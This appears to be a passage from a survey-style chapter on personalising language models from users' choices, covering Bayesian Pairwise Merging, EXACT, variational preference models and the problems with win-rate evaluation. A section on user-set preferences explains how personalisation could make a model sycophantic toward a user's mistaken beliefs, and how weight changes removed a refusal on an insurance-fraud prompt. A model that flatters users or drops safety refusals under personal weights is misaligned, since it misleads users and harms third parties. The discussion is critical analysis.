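In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a person's choices to set the coefficients for merging experts, which are adapters each trained on one predefined reward. Their method, Bayesian Pairwise Merging (BPM), needs a library of these experts but no preference data from other users. They built three libraries, with 29 experts for summarising radiology reports, 21 for captioning images and 16 for writing stories.

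BPM first turns each choice into a reward contrast. It puts all the rewards on a common scale, subtracts one answer's scores from the other's, and divides by the largest absolute difference. For example, differences of (0.5, −2, 1) become (0.25, −1, 0.5). Because every contrast then has the same maximum size, pairs with extreme scores don't dominate. But this also discards the overall size of the differences, so tiny and huge differences in the same proportions produce the same contrast.

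The probability of a choice is then σ(w·d/τ), where d is the contrast in favour of the chosen answer. BPM estimates τ along with the weights. Since w·d can't exceed 1, fixing τ at 1 would cap the probability of any choice at 73%.

Before making any choices, every user of a library has the same prior. The prior for the weights is a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, which covers all sets of non-negative weights that add up to 1 and treats the rewards alike. A concentration parameter controls how evenly the weight is spread. Shen and colleagues set it separately for each task, based on how the rewards vary together and without using any user's choices. With 29 rewards, the average weight is 0.034 and its standard deviation is 0.07, so the prior favors a few large weights and many near zero. The prior for τ has a median of 2. At that value, the probability of the clearest choice is only 62%,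 so BPM initially treats users as quite erratic.

Multiplying the prior by the probabilities of the observed choices gives the posterior, as in Carla's table but over a continuous range of weights. With 29 weights, no one can list all the combinations, so BPM draws several thousand samples from the posterior. Their average becomes the merge coefficients:

λ = E[w | choices]

If the five values in Carla's table were the only possibilities, her merged model would weight the conciseness expert at 67% and the detail expert at 33%. A user who hasn't made any choices gets the uniform merge, in which all experts have equal coefficients. Adding a new user requires estimating the user's weights, which runs on ordinary processors, and merging the experts once, but it doesn't require training the language model.

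### What has to hold for the merge to be optimal

Shen and colleagues show that, with enough choices, BPM reaches the best merged model for a user if two assumptions hold:

- **Bradley–Terry choices.** The user has fixed weights w and a fixed τ, and chooses independently each time with the probabilities in the formula.
- **Preference–merge correspondence.** Among all the merged models, the one with λ = w gives this user the highest average reward.

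If the choices follow the formula and the compared answers differ in enough ways, the posterior mean converges to the user's true weights. If the choices don't follow the formula, it converges to the weights that best fit them, which can depend on which answers the user saw.

Even the correct weights can produce the wrong model if the correspondence fails. The earlier results on merging give reasons to doubt it, and so does a test by Shen and colleagues. For each set of weights estimated in the captioning task, they scored the individual experts, the uniform merge and 20 random merges by the reward under those weights. The best of these was always a single expert, and it scored higher than BPM's merge in 125 of 126 cases. A single expert is also a merge, with one coefficient equal to 1 and the rest 0, so if the estimated weights were correct, the correspondence would have failed in nearly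 every case.

This test used the estimated reward, so the user may not have preferred the single expert's captions. In another test, on radiology summaries, Shen and colleagues trained new models directly on the weighted rewards of two simulated users, a ward clinician and an emergency doctor. The ward clinician preferred the newly trained model to BPM's merge in 59% of decided comparisons, and the emergency doctor in 49%. Both intervals include 50%, so training a separate model on the same weights showed no clear benefit.

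### How BPM compared with other methods

The main experiments used 19 simulated users, six for summaries, six for captions and seven for stories. Most were language models given a written description of a person, such as a magazine editor who wants vivid prose or a librarian choosing stories for young children. The same model, with the same description, made the choices and then judged the answers to new prompts.

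The table shows how often the simulated users preferred BPM's answers after 100 choices. A value below 50% means they preferred the other method's answers more often. The percentages leave out ties and any pair where the verdict changed when the answers swapped places.

| BPM compared with | Radiology summaries | Image captions | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform merge | 91.7% | 77.1% | 64.3% |
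| Base model | 76.8% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| Merge with weights guessed from the user's description | 59.6% | 72.0% | 58.9% |
| Best of eight answers from the uniform merge | 82.5% | 67.6% | 56.8% |
| Maximum likelihood merge | 28.4% | 44.7% | 43.4% |
| Adapted Spectral Souping | 24.3% | 15.6% | 33.2% |
| DPO on the user's own choices | 37.9% | 7.9% | 36.1% |

BPM clearly beat the uniform merge on all three tasks, and it already had an advantage after ten choices. It also did better than a language model that estimated the weights from the user's description, even though BPM did not use the description. So the choices contain useful information about how to mix the experts.

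However, the uniform merge may be a weak opponent. On summaries, BPM won less often against the base model than against the uniform merge, which suggests that mixing all 29 experts equally made the summaries worse. (The comparison is only indirect, because the two win rates leave out different undecided pairs.)

Maximum likelihood uses the single set of weights that makes the choices most probable, without a prior. The simulated users preferred its answers to BPM's on all three tasks, by a wide margin on summaries. They also preferred an adapted version of Spectral Souping, which estimates coefficients from reward differences and allows negative ones. This version averages the adapters' full updates, whereas BPM averages their factors. When BPM also averaged the full updates, Spectral Souping still did better on captions and stories. DPO, which trained a new adapter on each user's 100 choices,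 did best on captions. With 500 choices, BPM matched Spectral Souping and beat DPO on summaries, but still lost to both on captions.

The 100 choices are also more consistent than a person's would be. For users defined by a description, Shen and colleagues kept a choice only if the simulated user picked the same answer whichever order the two answers appeared in, and they didn't count discarded choices toward the 100. A real user would have to look at more than 100 pairs to supply as many usable choices.

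All the users were simulated except in one small test, in which one author made about 100 choices between captions following the description of a picture-book editor and 89 following that of a magazine editor. The author then judged new captions without knowing which model had written them. As the picture-book editor, the author preferred the matching model 44 times and the uniform merge 8 times, with 48 ties. The matching model's win rate was therefore 85% if ties are left out and 68% if each counts as half a win. As the magazine editor, the author preferred the matching model 84 times and the uniform merge 7 times, with 9 ties. In direct comparisons between the two personalised models, the author strongly preferred the one that matched the description. But the author knew the hypothesis and was following instructions, so the test gives little evidence of how well BPM would learn an ordinary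 user's own preferences.

### What the posterior adds

Even if maximum likelihood gives answers that users like better, BPM has the benefit of producing more stable coefficients when the user has made few choices. Shen and colleagues fitted the coefficients to three different samples of a user's choices and added up the absolute differences between the results, which can't exceed 2 for coefficients like these. After 25 choices between summaries, the average difference was 0.11 for BPM and 1.00 for maximum likelihood. After 100, it was 0.47 and 0.81, and after 500 the two were close. With BPM, a user's model would therefore depend less on which pairs they happened to see at the start.

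BPM's coefficients are stable partly because the prior keeps them near the uniform merge, which also limits how far the model adapts. Maximum likelihood gives more extreme coefficients, which may be why users preferred its answers. The posterior mean minimises the expected squared error in the weights, which does not necessarily produce the best answer. For example, if the posterior gives equal chances that a user cares only about conciseness or only about detail, its mean is an equal mix of the two, which neither kind of user would choose.

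The posterior also shows how uncertain each weight is. In simulations where the true weights came from BPM's own prior, its 90% intervals for w/τ contained the true value 88.9% of the time after 10 choices and 89.2% after 25. This is close to the intended 90%, but intervals from the prior alone were just as accurate and slightly narrower, so the result doesn't show that the choices reduced the uncertainty. In further simulations with up to 100 choices, the intervals for the weights were still 92–100% as wide as the prior's. When Shen and colleagues doubled the prior's concentration without changing the simulated users, the intervals for the weights contained the true value only 71–77% of the time.

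The choices can improve the merge even when the individual weights remain uncertain. Ten choices can distinguish at most ten directions in the space of weights, while the summary library has 28. Many of its rewards also overlap, including ten that measure similarity to a reference text in different ways. A user's choices may show that this similarity matters without showing which of the ten measures matters most. If the corresponding experts behave alike, how the merge divides the weight among them makes little difference.

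BPM doesn't use its uncertainty to improve the model. It works from a fixed set of choices, and two users with the same posterior mean get the same merge even if one posterior is much wider. Win rates tended to be higher for users with less uncertain estimates, though the relationship was weak for stories. A system could use the posterior to decide when to ask another question and which pair to show, as PReF does with its own measure of uncertainty, but Shen and colleagues didn't test this.

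## Preferences that one set of weights cannot express

Most of the methods so far, including PReF, LoRe and Bayesian Pairwise Merging (BPM), describe a user by one fixed set of weights on a list of reward dimensions. Some users don't fit this description, and more data about them won't help. For example, they may want every quality to reach some minimum level, or want different qualities for different prompts.

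### A balanced answer that no weights select

Suppose the medium of Ana and Ben's three answers scored (0.4, 0.4) for conciseness and detail instead of (0.6, 0.6), while the short answer still scored (1, 0) and the detailed one (0, 1). With nonnegative weights that add up to 1, the medium answer's weighted reward is always 0.4. The larger weight is at least 0.5, so the short or the detailed answer always scores higher. Yet Emil, who wants at least 0.3 on both qualities, would reject those two and choose the medium one.

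This is a general limit of weighted sums. According to the survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025), optimizing a weighted sum finds only solutions on the convex part of the Pareto front, where the trade-off curve bulges outwards. The medium answer is Pareto-optimal among the three, but it lies in a dent between the other two, so no choice of weights selects it.

Estimating weights from Emil's choices would also give misleading results. Preferring the medium answer to the short one implies a conciseness weight below 0.4, while preferring it to the detailed one implies a weight above 0.6, so no weight fits both choices. A Bradley–Terry model with an adjustable temperature then fits best when the temperature is as high as possible, as if Emil chose at random. If the weights can be negative, as in PReF, the fitted weights for conciseness and detail may both be negative, as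 if he disliked both, and the model would rank an answer scoring (0, 0) above the medium one.

Weighted guidance makes Emil's preferred answer, the medium one, less likely. Suppose the base model writes all three answers equally often and β is 0.25. The medium answer is most likely when the weights are equal, but even then the ideal model writes it only 25% of the time, down from 33% without guidance. With β = 0.05, the figure drops to 6%.

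Applying Emil's thresholds to the separate value functions in VAS doesn't solve this. A beginning that is equally likely to lead to the short or the detailed answer has expected values of (0.5, 0.5), so it seems to pass both thresholds even though neither answer passes both. A value network trained on Emil's rule would correctly give this beginning a value of zero, but he would need his own training run.

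Merging could serve Emil better, because a system can try any coefficients, regardless of its estimate of his weights. But the usual measure of success, the average reward, can favor the wrong merge. Suppose one expert always writes the short answer and the other always the detailed one. A merged model that writes each half the time averages (0.5, 0.5), which satisfies linear mode connectivity, but Emil rejects every answer. A merge that always wrote the medium answer would suit him perfectly, yet it would average (0.4, 0.4) and violate linear mode connectivity. To find this merge, the system would have to check individual answers against his thresholds. BPM doesn't make this check, because it uses the estimated weights as the coefficients.

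Best-of-N can apply any rule to the scores. If the base model writes the medium answer a third of the time, four samples have an 80% chance of including it. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) proposes SITAlign, which builds thresholds into generation. It maximises one main objective while requiring the others to reach an acceptable level. With conciseness as the main objective and a minimum of 0.3 for detail, this rule selects the medium answer.

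Another option is Tchebycheff scalarisation, which scores an answer by its worst weighted shortfall from an ideal. With an ideal of (1, 1) and equal weights, the medium answer wins because its worst weighted shortfall is 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the short and detailed answers. In principle, changing the weights can reach every part of the Pareto front, but training on this objective is slower because the maximum isn't smooth. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested the method in small simulated environments with 11 sets of weights. The method found several solutions that were hard to find with weighted sums, but not the whole front. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that non-linear combinations consistently made PPO perform worse because they conflict with its clipping. So training an expert directly on a rule like Emil's may not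 work well with PPO, the standard algorithm.

### Preferences that depend on the prompt

A user's weights may also differ between prompts. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) calls this a contextual preference shift. In one example, a user who asked about cooking lasagne preferred an answer with ingredients and numbered steps. For tips on last-minute cramming, the same user preferred a flowing paragraph to a numbered list.

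This example may not show a shift in style, because a fixed weight on usefulness would also explain the user's choice. The rejected lasagne answer said only that there were many great recipes and that the choice was personal, so the user may have preferred the other answer because it contained a recipe.

Yu and colleagues formalise the problem by assuming that a user's prompts come from several topics. Each prompt x becomes a vector φ(x), an embedding that places similar prompts close together, and this vector is its topic's centre plus noise:

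φ(x) = μₜ + ε

A single profile for the user corresponds to the average over all prompts. For topic j, its expected squared error is

‖μ̄ − μⱼ‖² + (a variance term that shrinks with more data)

where μ̄ is the average of the topic centres, weighted by how common each topic is. If two equally common topics have centres 2 apart, the pooled average misses each centre by 1, however many prompts the user supplies. Finding the right topic first removes this error, provided that the topics are far apart and each has enough examples.

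The theorem concerns prompt vectors rather than preferences. It shows that a system can tell cooking questions from study questions, but assumes that the user's preferences divide the same way.

EXACT itself uses a list of 42 attributes, based on Drift's, such as "concise", "formal" and "humor". It works in three steps:

1. For each past prompt x, with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, it finds the attribute that, when added to the prompt, gives the highest value of log π(y⁺ | x, A) − log π(y⁻ | x, A), where A is the set of attributes in the prompt.
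2. It keeps that attribute and repeats the search until A contains three.
3. For a new prompt, it finds the most similar past prompt and appends that prompt's three attributes to the new one.

This greedy search evaluates 123 sets for each past choice, rather than all 11,480 possible sets of three. In a check on the summary data, it achieved 90% to 97% of the best possible score. During generation, the base model runs as usual with a slightly longer prompt, and finding the attributes takes about 5% of the total time. EXACT is a form of preference prompting in which past choices determine the prompt's wording.

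### How EXACT did against other methods

Yu and colleagues tested EXACT on PRISM and on human comparisons of summaries, with ten users from each dataset. They used 80% of each user's choices to select attributes and the rest for testing, then repeated the process with two more samples of users. The table shows how often each method scored the preferred answer higher.

| Method | PRISM: Llama 8B | PRISM: Gemma 9B | PRISM: Qwen 7B | Summaries: Llama 8B | Summaries: Gemma 9B | Summaries: Qwen 7B |
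|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past choices in the prompt | 57.2% | 59.3% | 54.8% | 57.5% | 63.6% | 54.0% |
| Drift | 59.0% | 61.3% | 56.2% | 58.7% | 58.2% | 55.6% |
| Reward model for each user | 54.8% | 58.9% | 49.6% | 54.2% | 54.3% | 60.8% |
| EXACT | 66.6% | 65.9% | 66.4% | 65.1% | 66.0% | 60.3% |

EXACT came first in five of the six settings, and it beat Drift by about 5 to 10 points. The paper discusses PAD as related work but doesn't include it in the comparison.

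The test sets were small. A PRISM user had about 20 choices, which leaves four for testing, so a group of ten users had about 40 test choices. With so few, chance alone would typically shift a group's accuracy by about 7 points. But the paper reports standard deviations of about 1 point or less between the groups, and it's hard to see how they could be so small.

In a second test, Gemini-3-Flash was given a user's past choices and had to pick the better of two new summaries, without ties. EXACT beat the base model in 74% of comparisons on Llama, 78% on Gemma and 72% on Qwen, while Drift beat it in 68%, 66% and 69%. With 15 prompts for each of ten users, the margin of error is about 7 points, so only the difference on Gemma is fairly convincing. The paper describes the baseline in one place as the plain base model and in another as the base model with the user's past choices in its prompt,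 which would be much harder to beat.

To test whether adapting to the prompt matters, Yu and colleagues replaced retrieval with one attribute set for all of a user's prompts. Accuracy on summaries fell from 65% to 57% with Llama, from 66% to 57% with Gemma and from 61% to 54% with Qwen. But they chose the set with the highest training score, and if that score came from a single past choice, the set may describe the user badly. A fairer baseline would be the set that best fits all the past choices together. Another useful control would be to copy attributes from a random past prompt, which would test whether the similarity between prompts matters.

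The case studies have a similar problem. For one user, ten test prompts retrieved only two past prompts, whose attributes were "formal, concise, principled" and "concise, emotion, base". Yu and colleagues interpret the difference as the user's preferences changing with the topic. It could also be noise, since EXACT fits three attributes to a single choice.

### Qualities missing from the library

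No set of weights can express a preference for a quality that the reward dimensions leave out. Suppose the library covers only conciseness and detail, and a user wants jokes. If two answers have the same scores on both dimensions and only one contains a joke, their weighted rewards are equal for every w, so the user's choice between them gives no information about w. If funny answers also tend to be longer, the system may give detail a high weight and produce long answers without jokes.

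Shen and colleagues gave some of their simulated users preferences that the reward library didn't represent, but the main results average over all users. A more direct test used five simulated users who scored stories with weighted rubrics hidden from BPM. BPM beat the uniform merge in 66% of decided comparisons after 100 of these users' choices and in 75% after 500. This shows that BPM can approximate preferences that aren't defined in terms of the reward library, but not what happens when a rubric requires something the experts cannot do.

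Learning the dimensions from many users, as PReF and LoRe do, reduces the risk that designers overlook a common preference. But the learned dimensions will still leave out a taste that hardly anyone in the training group shares.

### Preferences that change over time

Standard weight estimation counts old and new choices equally. If someone makes 50 choices as a beginner and then ten as an expert, the new choices are only 17% of the record. One remedy is to reduce a choice's influence by 10% each time a newer one arrives. The ten new choices would then have 65% of the total influence. The estimate would also become noisier, because even a very long record would provide only as much information as about 19 equally weighted choices.

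EXACT can add new choices without retraining, but it doesn't favour recent ones. It retrieves the most similar past prompt regardless of age. If the same prompt appears more than once when it builds its index, it keeps the highest-scoring attributes, which may come from an older choice.

Shen and colleagues tested whether a merged model follows a change in feedback. As they shifted the choices from those of a user with literary tastes towards those of a fan of genre fiction, the literary judge chose the resulting models' writing less often and the genre judge, overall, chose it more often. So refitting the coefficients on new choices changes the output in the right direction. But they fitted each model to a fixed set of choices, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a system would detect a change in a real user's taste, or whether it would mistake a few unusual requests for such a change.

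### Keeping a distribution over a user's preferences

When a record is short or inconsistent, a single estimate of the user's preferences can be misleading. Variational preference learning (VPL) therefore encodes the choices as a normal distribution over possible preference vectors, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026), a later variant, draws one vector as

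z = μ + σ·ε

where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution. The reward model receives z together with the prompt and the answer. Because it is a neural network, its reward need not be a weighted sum of fixed dimensions, so in principle it could represent a rule like Emil's.

VPL is trained to predict each user's choices, with a penalty when a user's distribution over z differs from the standard normal. The penalty is zero when every user's distribution is the standard normal. If the reward model can predict most choices from the text alone, it may make little use of z, and VPL then becomes an ordinary pooled reward model. This failure is called posterior collapse.

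Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL collapsed at every penalty strength they tried on a dataset with four kinds of simulated user, who cared about helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following or truthfulness. Their method, SPL, creates an opposite for every user by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. It then trains the encoder to give the two users opposite means and equal variances, which is impossible if the encoder ignores the choices. SPL also uses a more flexible distribution than the normal distribution. With an 8-billion-parameter model, SPL predicted 62.2% of choices correctly, compared with 57.1% for VPL and 57.4% for a pooled reward model.

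Even when VPL avoided collapse, it was barely more accurate than the pooled model. With only two kinds of user and the same settings, it did use its preference vectors, but its accuracy was 62.7%, compared with 62.6% for the pooled model and 63.7% for SPL.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) returns to weighted rewards but derives the weights from a distribution. Its method, VRF, turns each of a user's past choices into a normal distribution, then combines these so that more certain choices count more. If one choice's distribution has mean 1 and variance 1 and another's has mean 4 and variance 2, the combined distribution has mean 2 and variance 0.67. VRF compares this distribution with several learned ones, each linked to a basic reward, and gives the most weight to the rewards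 whose distributions are closest.

The combined variance depends on the variances of the individual choices but not on how far apart their means are. In the example, it would still be 0.67 if the second choice had a mean of 40 instead of 4. VRF's estimate therefore becomes more certain as choices accumulate, even when they contradict each other, unless the encoder already marked the individual choices as uncertain. Lee and colleagues want estimates to be more uncertain for users with varied preferences, but this formula doesn't ensure that.

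VRF also gives each user a single set of non-negative weights. The spread between the basic rewards makes VRF's predictions less confident but never changes which answer it predicts the user will prefer. Unless one of the learned rewards captures Emil's rule, VRF can't express it either. Lee and colleagues leave for future work preferences that depend on the prompt or change over time.

For new PRISM users, VRF predicted 61.6% of choices correctly, compared with 60.2% for the pooled reward model, 59.7% for LoRe and 58.8% for VPL. LoRe's own paper reported that it beat a pooled model on PRISM by 10 points, but the two studies used different reward models, and the pooled model in the VRF study was fully fine-tuned. The benefit of personal weights seems to depend a lot on how strong the pooled model is.

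VRF's gain in accuracy was small, but its probabilities were clearly more reliable than the pooled model's. On PRISM, the average gap between the predicted probability of a choice and how often users made it was 0.03 for VRF and 0.08 for the pooled model. A system could use these probabilities to decide when to ask another question instead of personalising on weak evidence. The comparison doesn't include a version of VRF with point estimates, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from modelling uncertainty.

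### Which preferences a user should be able to set

PAD and MOD treat harmlessness as one dimension among several, such as helpfulness and humour. Lowering the weight on harmlessness is mathematically the same as lowering the weight on humour. But a harmful answer can hurt people other than the user, and those people had no say in the weights.

Kirk, Vidgen, Röttger and Hale argued for limits on personalisation in a 2023 preprint, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2024 as *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals*. They accept that personalisation can help people whom an average model serves badly, but warn that it can also reinforce a user's biases and increase polarisation. They propose that users adapt the model within limits set by the provider, and that the provider work within limits set by national or international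 rules.

Providers and a small group of paid raters currently decide what is acceptable for everyone, a problem that Kirk and her co-authors raise. A single harmlessness score can combine swearing, medical detail and instructions for fraud. A novelist may reasonably want violent dialogue, and a nurse may need to know which dose of a drug is dangerous. If the only control is the overall weight on harmlessness, a provider must either refuse these requests or also relax its protection against fraud. Splitting the score into separate dimensions would let users control language and tone while the provider controls the rest.

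There is some evidence that such weights affect safety. In Lin and colleagues' insurance-fraud example, changing the weights alone removed a refusal, but one prompt isn't enough to tell how often this would happen.

Personalisation could also make a model agree with a user's mistakes. EXACT's 42 attributes include "sycophant" and "conspiracy". Suppose a user wrongly believes that a supplement cures colds and prefers an answer that agrees. If "sycophant" raises the probability of that answer relative to the accurate one, EXACT may store the attribute and retrieve it for the user's next health question. Matching attributes to topics would then make the model most agreeable on the subjects where the user is wrong. The tests of EXACT, SPL and VRF measured how well the methods fitted users' choices, so a method that made the model flatter users could score well.

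EXACT's attributes are readable, so a user could find "sycophant" in the stored profile and remove it. This would be much harder with VPL's preference vector. Yu and colleagues recommend letting users opt out and want safety guardrails that apply regardless of personalisation.

A minimum weight on harmlessness would not be such a guardrail. Suppose the provider requires a weight of at least 0.3 and the user gives the remaining 0.7 to helpfulness. A harmful answer that scores 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness has a weighted reward of 1.1. A safe answer that scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness has a weighted reward of 0.65, so the harmful answer wins. The provider could instead set a threshold like Emil's, excluding every answer with a harmlessness score below zero and applying the user's weights to the rest. The threshold applies whatever the weights are, but if the reward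 model wrongly rates a harmful answer as safe, that answer passes and may then be selected because of a high weight on helpfulness.

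## Measuring whether an answer suits the user

A win rate means little unless we know whose preference the test used, who judged the answers, and what the judge compared them with. The tests described so far differ in all three.

| Test | Preference | Judge | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized Soups | Described kinds of user | GPT-4 and crowdworkers | Five other methods |
| PAD | Qualities on the researchers' list | Reward models and GPT-4 | The base model |
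| Bayesian Pairwise Merging | Simulated users | The same simulated users | A uniform merge and other methods |
| LoRe on PRISM | Real participants | The participants' recorded choices | A pooled reward model |
| PReF's volunteer study | The volunteers' own | The volunteers | GPT-4o's answer |

A user may ask for concise answers but usually choose the longer of two, so a method's answers can match the preferences they describe without suiting them.

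Comparing a user's model with one personalised for someone else can show whether its advantage is specific to that user. Suppose Ana prefers her own model's answers to the base model's 70% of the time, but also prefers Ben's model to the base model 64% of the time. Most of her model's advantage comes from changes that suit both of them, such as clearer explanations, which ordinary training could give everyone. Testing her model only against the base model wouldn't reveal this. Shen and colleagues compared two personalised models directly in their small test with one author, but most of the studies lack such a control.

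### When the same model supplies the preferences and judges the answers

The tests of Personalized Soups and Bayesian Pairwise Merging are circular because, in each, the model that judged the answers had also supplied the preferences the method learned from.

Let u(y) be how much a real person who fits a simulated user's description would like answer y, and let b(y) be the effect of the model's biases, such as favoring long answers. The simulated choices depend on u + b, so a method trained on them learns to favor answers with high u + b. The same model then scores those answers by u + b, so the test cannot measure how large b is.

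Suppose a personalised answer suits the person less than the generic one, by 0.2, but is longer, which adds 0.8 to the score from the model simulating that person. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the simulated user prefers the personalised answer 65% of the time and the real person prefers it 45% of the time. Collecting more simulated choices doesn't help, because the method then estimates the model's bias towards longer answers more precisely instead of removing it.

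A circular test can still show that a method recovers a consistent preference from choices and produces answers that fit it. A method that fails with a simulated user is unlikely to succeed with a human, whose choices are less consistent. But comparisons between methods can be misleading even when all of them learn from the same simulated user. For example, DPO on each user's own choices beat Bayesian Pairwise Merging on image captions. DPO trains a whole adapter, while the merge adjusts only 21 coefficients, so some of DPO's advantage could come from fitting the simulator's quirks more closely.

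Using a judge model from a different company avoids the habits peculiar to one model, but not those that language models share. Human judges are a stronger check. In the Personalized Soups study, crowdworkers ranked Prompted-MORL above the method that GPT-4 had ranked first.

### Reward scores against GPT-4 in PAD's results

Even without circularity, two reasonable measures can rank the same methods very differently, as the reward models and GPT-4 did when Chen and colleagues tested PAD on the Personalized Soups prompts. The table lists the methods by GPT-4 win rate against the base model. Where the paper gives a choice, the table uses the version of each method that targets all three qualities.

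| Method | Average reward | Average GPT-4 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized Soups | −0.09 | 81% |
| PAD | 0.85 | 78% |
| Preference prompting | 0.18 | 76% |
| Prediction mixing (MOD) | 0.74 | 74% |
| MetaAligner | 0.32 | 71% |
| MODPO, a version of DPO for several objectives | 0.25 | 68% |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.58 | 62% |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.63 | 59% |
| Aligner, a second model that corrects answers | 0.19 | 51% |
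| MORLHF, PPO on the weighted sum of rewards | 0.68 | 33% |

Personalized Soups has a lower average reward than the base model's 0.32 but wins 81% of comparisons with it. MORLHF has more than twice the base model's reward but wins only 33%. The rank correlation between the reward and win-rate columns is −0.18, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse, so a method's reward is no help in predicting its win rate in this table.

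The scores for each quality show where the conflict lies.

| Method | Helpfulness: reward, wins | Harmlessness: reward, wins | Humour: reward, wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.06 | 0.83 | −0.93 |
| Personalized Soups | −0.72, 72% | 0.73, 92% | −0.30, 80% |
| MORLHF | 0.91, 14% | 0.84, 4% | 0.28, 82% |

Both methods improved on the base model's humour, whichever measure is used. MORLHF's higher average reward comes entirely from humour, which rose by 1.21 while the other two scores hardly changed. Humour also has a large influence on the average reward because its scores vary more, ranging over 2.9 points across all the methods, compared with 0.5 for harmlessness. The average win rate puts every quality on the same scale of 0 to 100%, so MORLHF's poor results for helpfulness and harmlessness have more effect on it.

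Personalized Soups has a low average mainly because of its helpfulness score. If that score were 1.06, like the base model's, instead of −0.72, its average would be 0.50. The low score is odd because Chen and colleagues trained the experts for this comparison with reward models from the same source as those used in the evaluation. Training on a reward should raise it, so something may have gone wrong in the training or the merge. The reward model's scores may also be inaccurate for text unlike its training data, since it builds on GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019. But a second reward model, ArmoRM, also rated Personalized Soups as less helpful than the base model, at 0.38 against 0.63. ArmoRM gave MORLHF only 0.31, which is consistent with GPT-4's unfavorable judgment of that method.

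The paper's sample prompt includes instructions to rate harmlessness, helpfulness and level of detail, and to consider accuracy, depth and creativity, so GPT-4 may have rewarded long, thorough answers whether or not they suited a particular preference. The sample doesn't mention humour, but GPT-4 presumably received different instructions for that quality, since otherwise the same MORLHF answers would be unlikely to win 82% of comparisons for humour and 4% for harmlessness.

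A win rate also counts how often an answer is better, while an average reward depends on how much better it is. If Personalized Soups beat the base model by 0.1 in 81% of cases and lost by 2.6 in the other 19%, its average reward would be about 0.41 lower than the base model's, as in the table. Both figures could therefore be accurate, but the paper doesn't show that the losses were that large.

Ties could explain one of the extreme results but not both. If most answers were equally harmless and ties did not count as wins, a 4% win rate would be unsurprising. But Personalized Soups won 92% for harmlessness, so GPT-4 would have had to find a clear improvement almost every time. On HelpSteer2 prompts, MORLHF won 60% for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness, although its rewards were again close to the base model's. The 4% therefore depends on something about the first set of prompts or how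 GPT-4 judged the answers to them.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that the reward models are sometimes unreliable. The disagreement alone can't show which measure is wrong, and no human judged these answers.

### What 50 prompts can show

When PAD targets one quality at a time, its average win rate is 84%, compared with 78% for preference prompting. The paper doesn't state how many comparisons each rate represents. The Personalized Soups set has 50 prompts, and most of the win rates for single qualities are even percentages, as they would be with 50 comparisons and no ties. But PAD's rates of 63%, 83% and 87% when it targets all three qualities would require either half-wins for ties or a different number of comparisons.

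With 50 comparisons for each method, a six-point gap on one quality corresponds to three prompts. The standard error of the difference between 84% and 78% is

√(0.84 · 0.16/50 + 0.78 · 0.22/50) ≈ 0.078

so the 95% margin of error is about 15 points. Combining the three qualities gives 150 comparisons per method and a margin of about 9 points, which is still larger than the gap.

This calculation treats the comparisons as independent. Both methods answered the same prompts, which could make the difference between them more precise, but each prompt appears three times, which makes the average less precise. Working out the combined effect would require the results for individual prompts. As a rough guide, about 330 independent comparisons per method would reduce the margin to six points, and about 670 would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. The 48-point gap between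 Personalized Soups and MORLHF is too large to be due to chance.

### Testing reward models on rubrics for individual users

Reward models both guide and evaluate many of these methods, so they need to recognise which answers suit a particular user. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built 2,830 pairs of answers to test whether they can. The questions come from LaMP-QA, a dataset that supplies, for each question, the user's past questions and a rubric of about five points that this user wants the answer to cover. The questions concern arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, or society and culture.

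Gemini-3-Flash wrote both answers in each pair. It was told to follow the rubric in the correct answer and to avoid the rubric's points in the other. In one example, the rubric includes communication with a supervisor. The correct answer encourages a structured conversation, while the other concentrates on technical advice. The benchmark therefore tests what an answer covers, rather than its tone or length.

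Five annotators rated the answers from 1 to 5, and Gemini rewrote those they found unsatisfactory. In the three subject areas, the correct answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 for following the rubric and the rejected answers 1.4 to 1.5. The rejected answers also received lower ratings for general quality, although Ma and colleagues conclude that the answers differ only in how well they fit the user. Average helpfulness was 4.3 to 4.6 for the rejected answers and 4.9 to 5.0 for the correct ones, so a reward model could sometimes choose correctly without using information about the user.

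The most accurate model was Gemini-3-Flash, which chose correctly in 72.4% of pairs in arts, 75.9% in lifestyle and 75.5% in society. Guessing would score 50%. These figures are often weaker evidence of personalisation than they seem, because the main test gives reward models only the question and the two answers, without the user's history. An accuracy of 75.9% therefore measures how often the answer a model judges better in general is also the one that suits the user.

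Ma and colleagues attribute this partial success to rubrics that overlap with common sense, such as advice to talk to one's supervisor. Style may also contribute. A simple classifier using only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", could tell correct from rejected answers with 61% to 65% accuracy, close to that of some reward models. However, rewording all the answers changed the accuracy of six reward models by no more than about 2 points, so they don't seem to depend much on exact wording.

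Adding the user's past questions directly to the input made the reward models less accurate. Ma and colleagues then trained a separate model to predict the rubric from those questions. Giving the reward models the predicted rubric restored their accuracy and often raised it above the original level. With the true rubric, Gemini-3-Flash chose correctly 98% to 99% of the time. This shows that the pairs are clear once one knows what the user wants, but that accuracy may be impossible to reach from the history alone, since someone's past questions about films, for example, don't necessarily reveal what they want to know about the next one.

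### From benchmark accuracy to better answers

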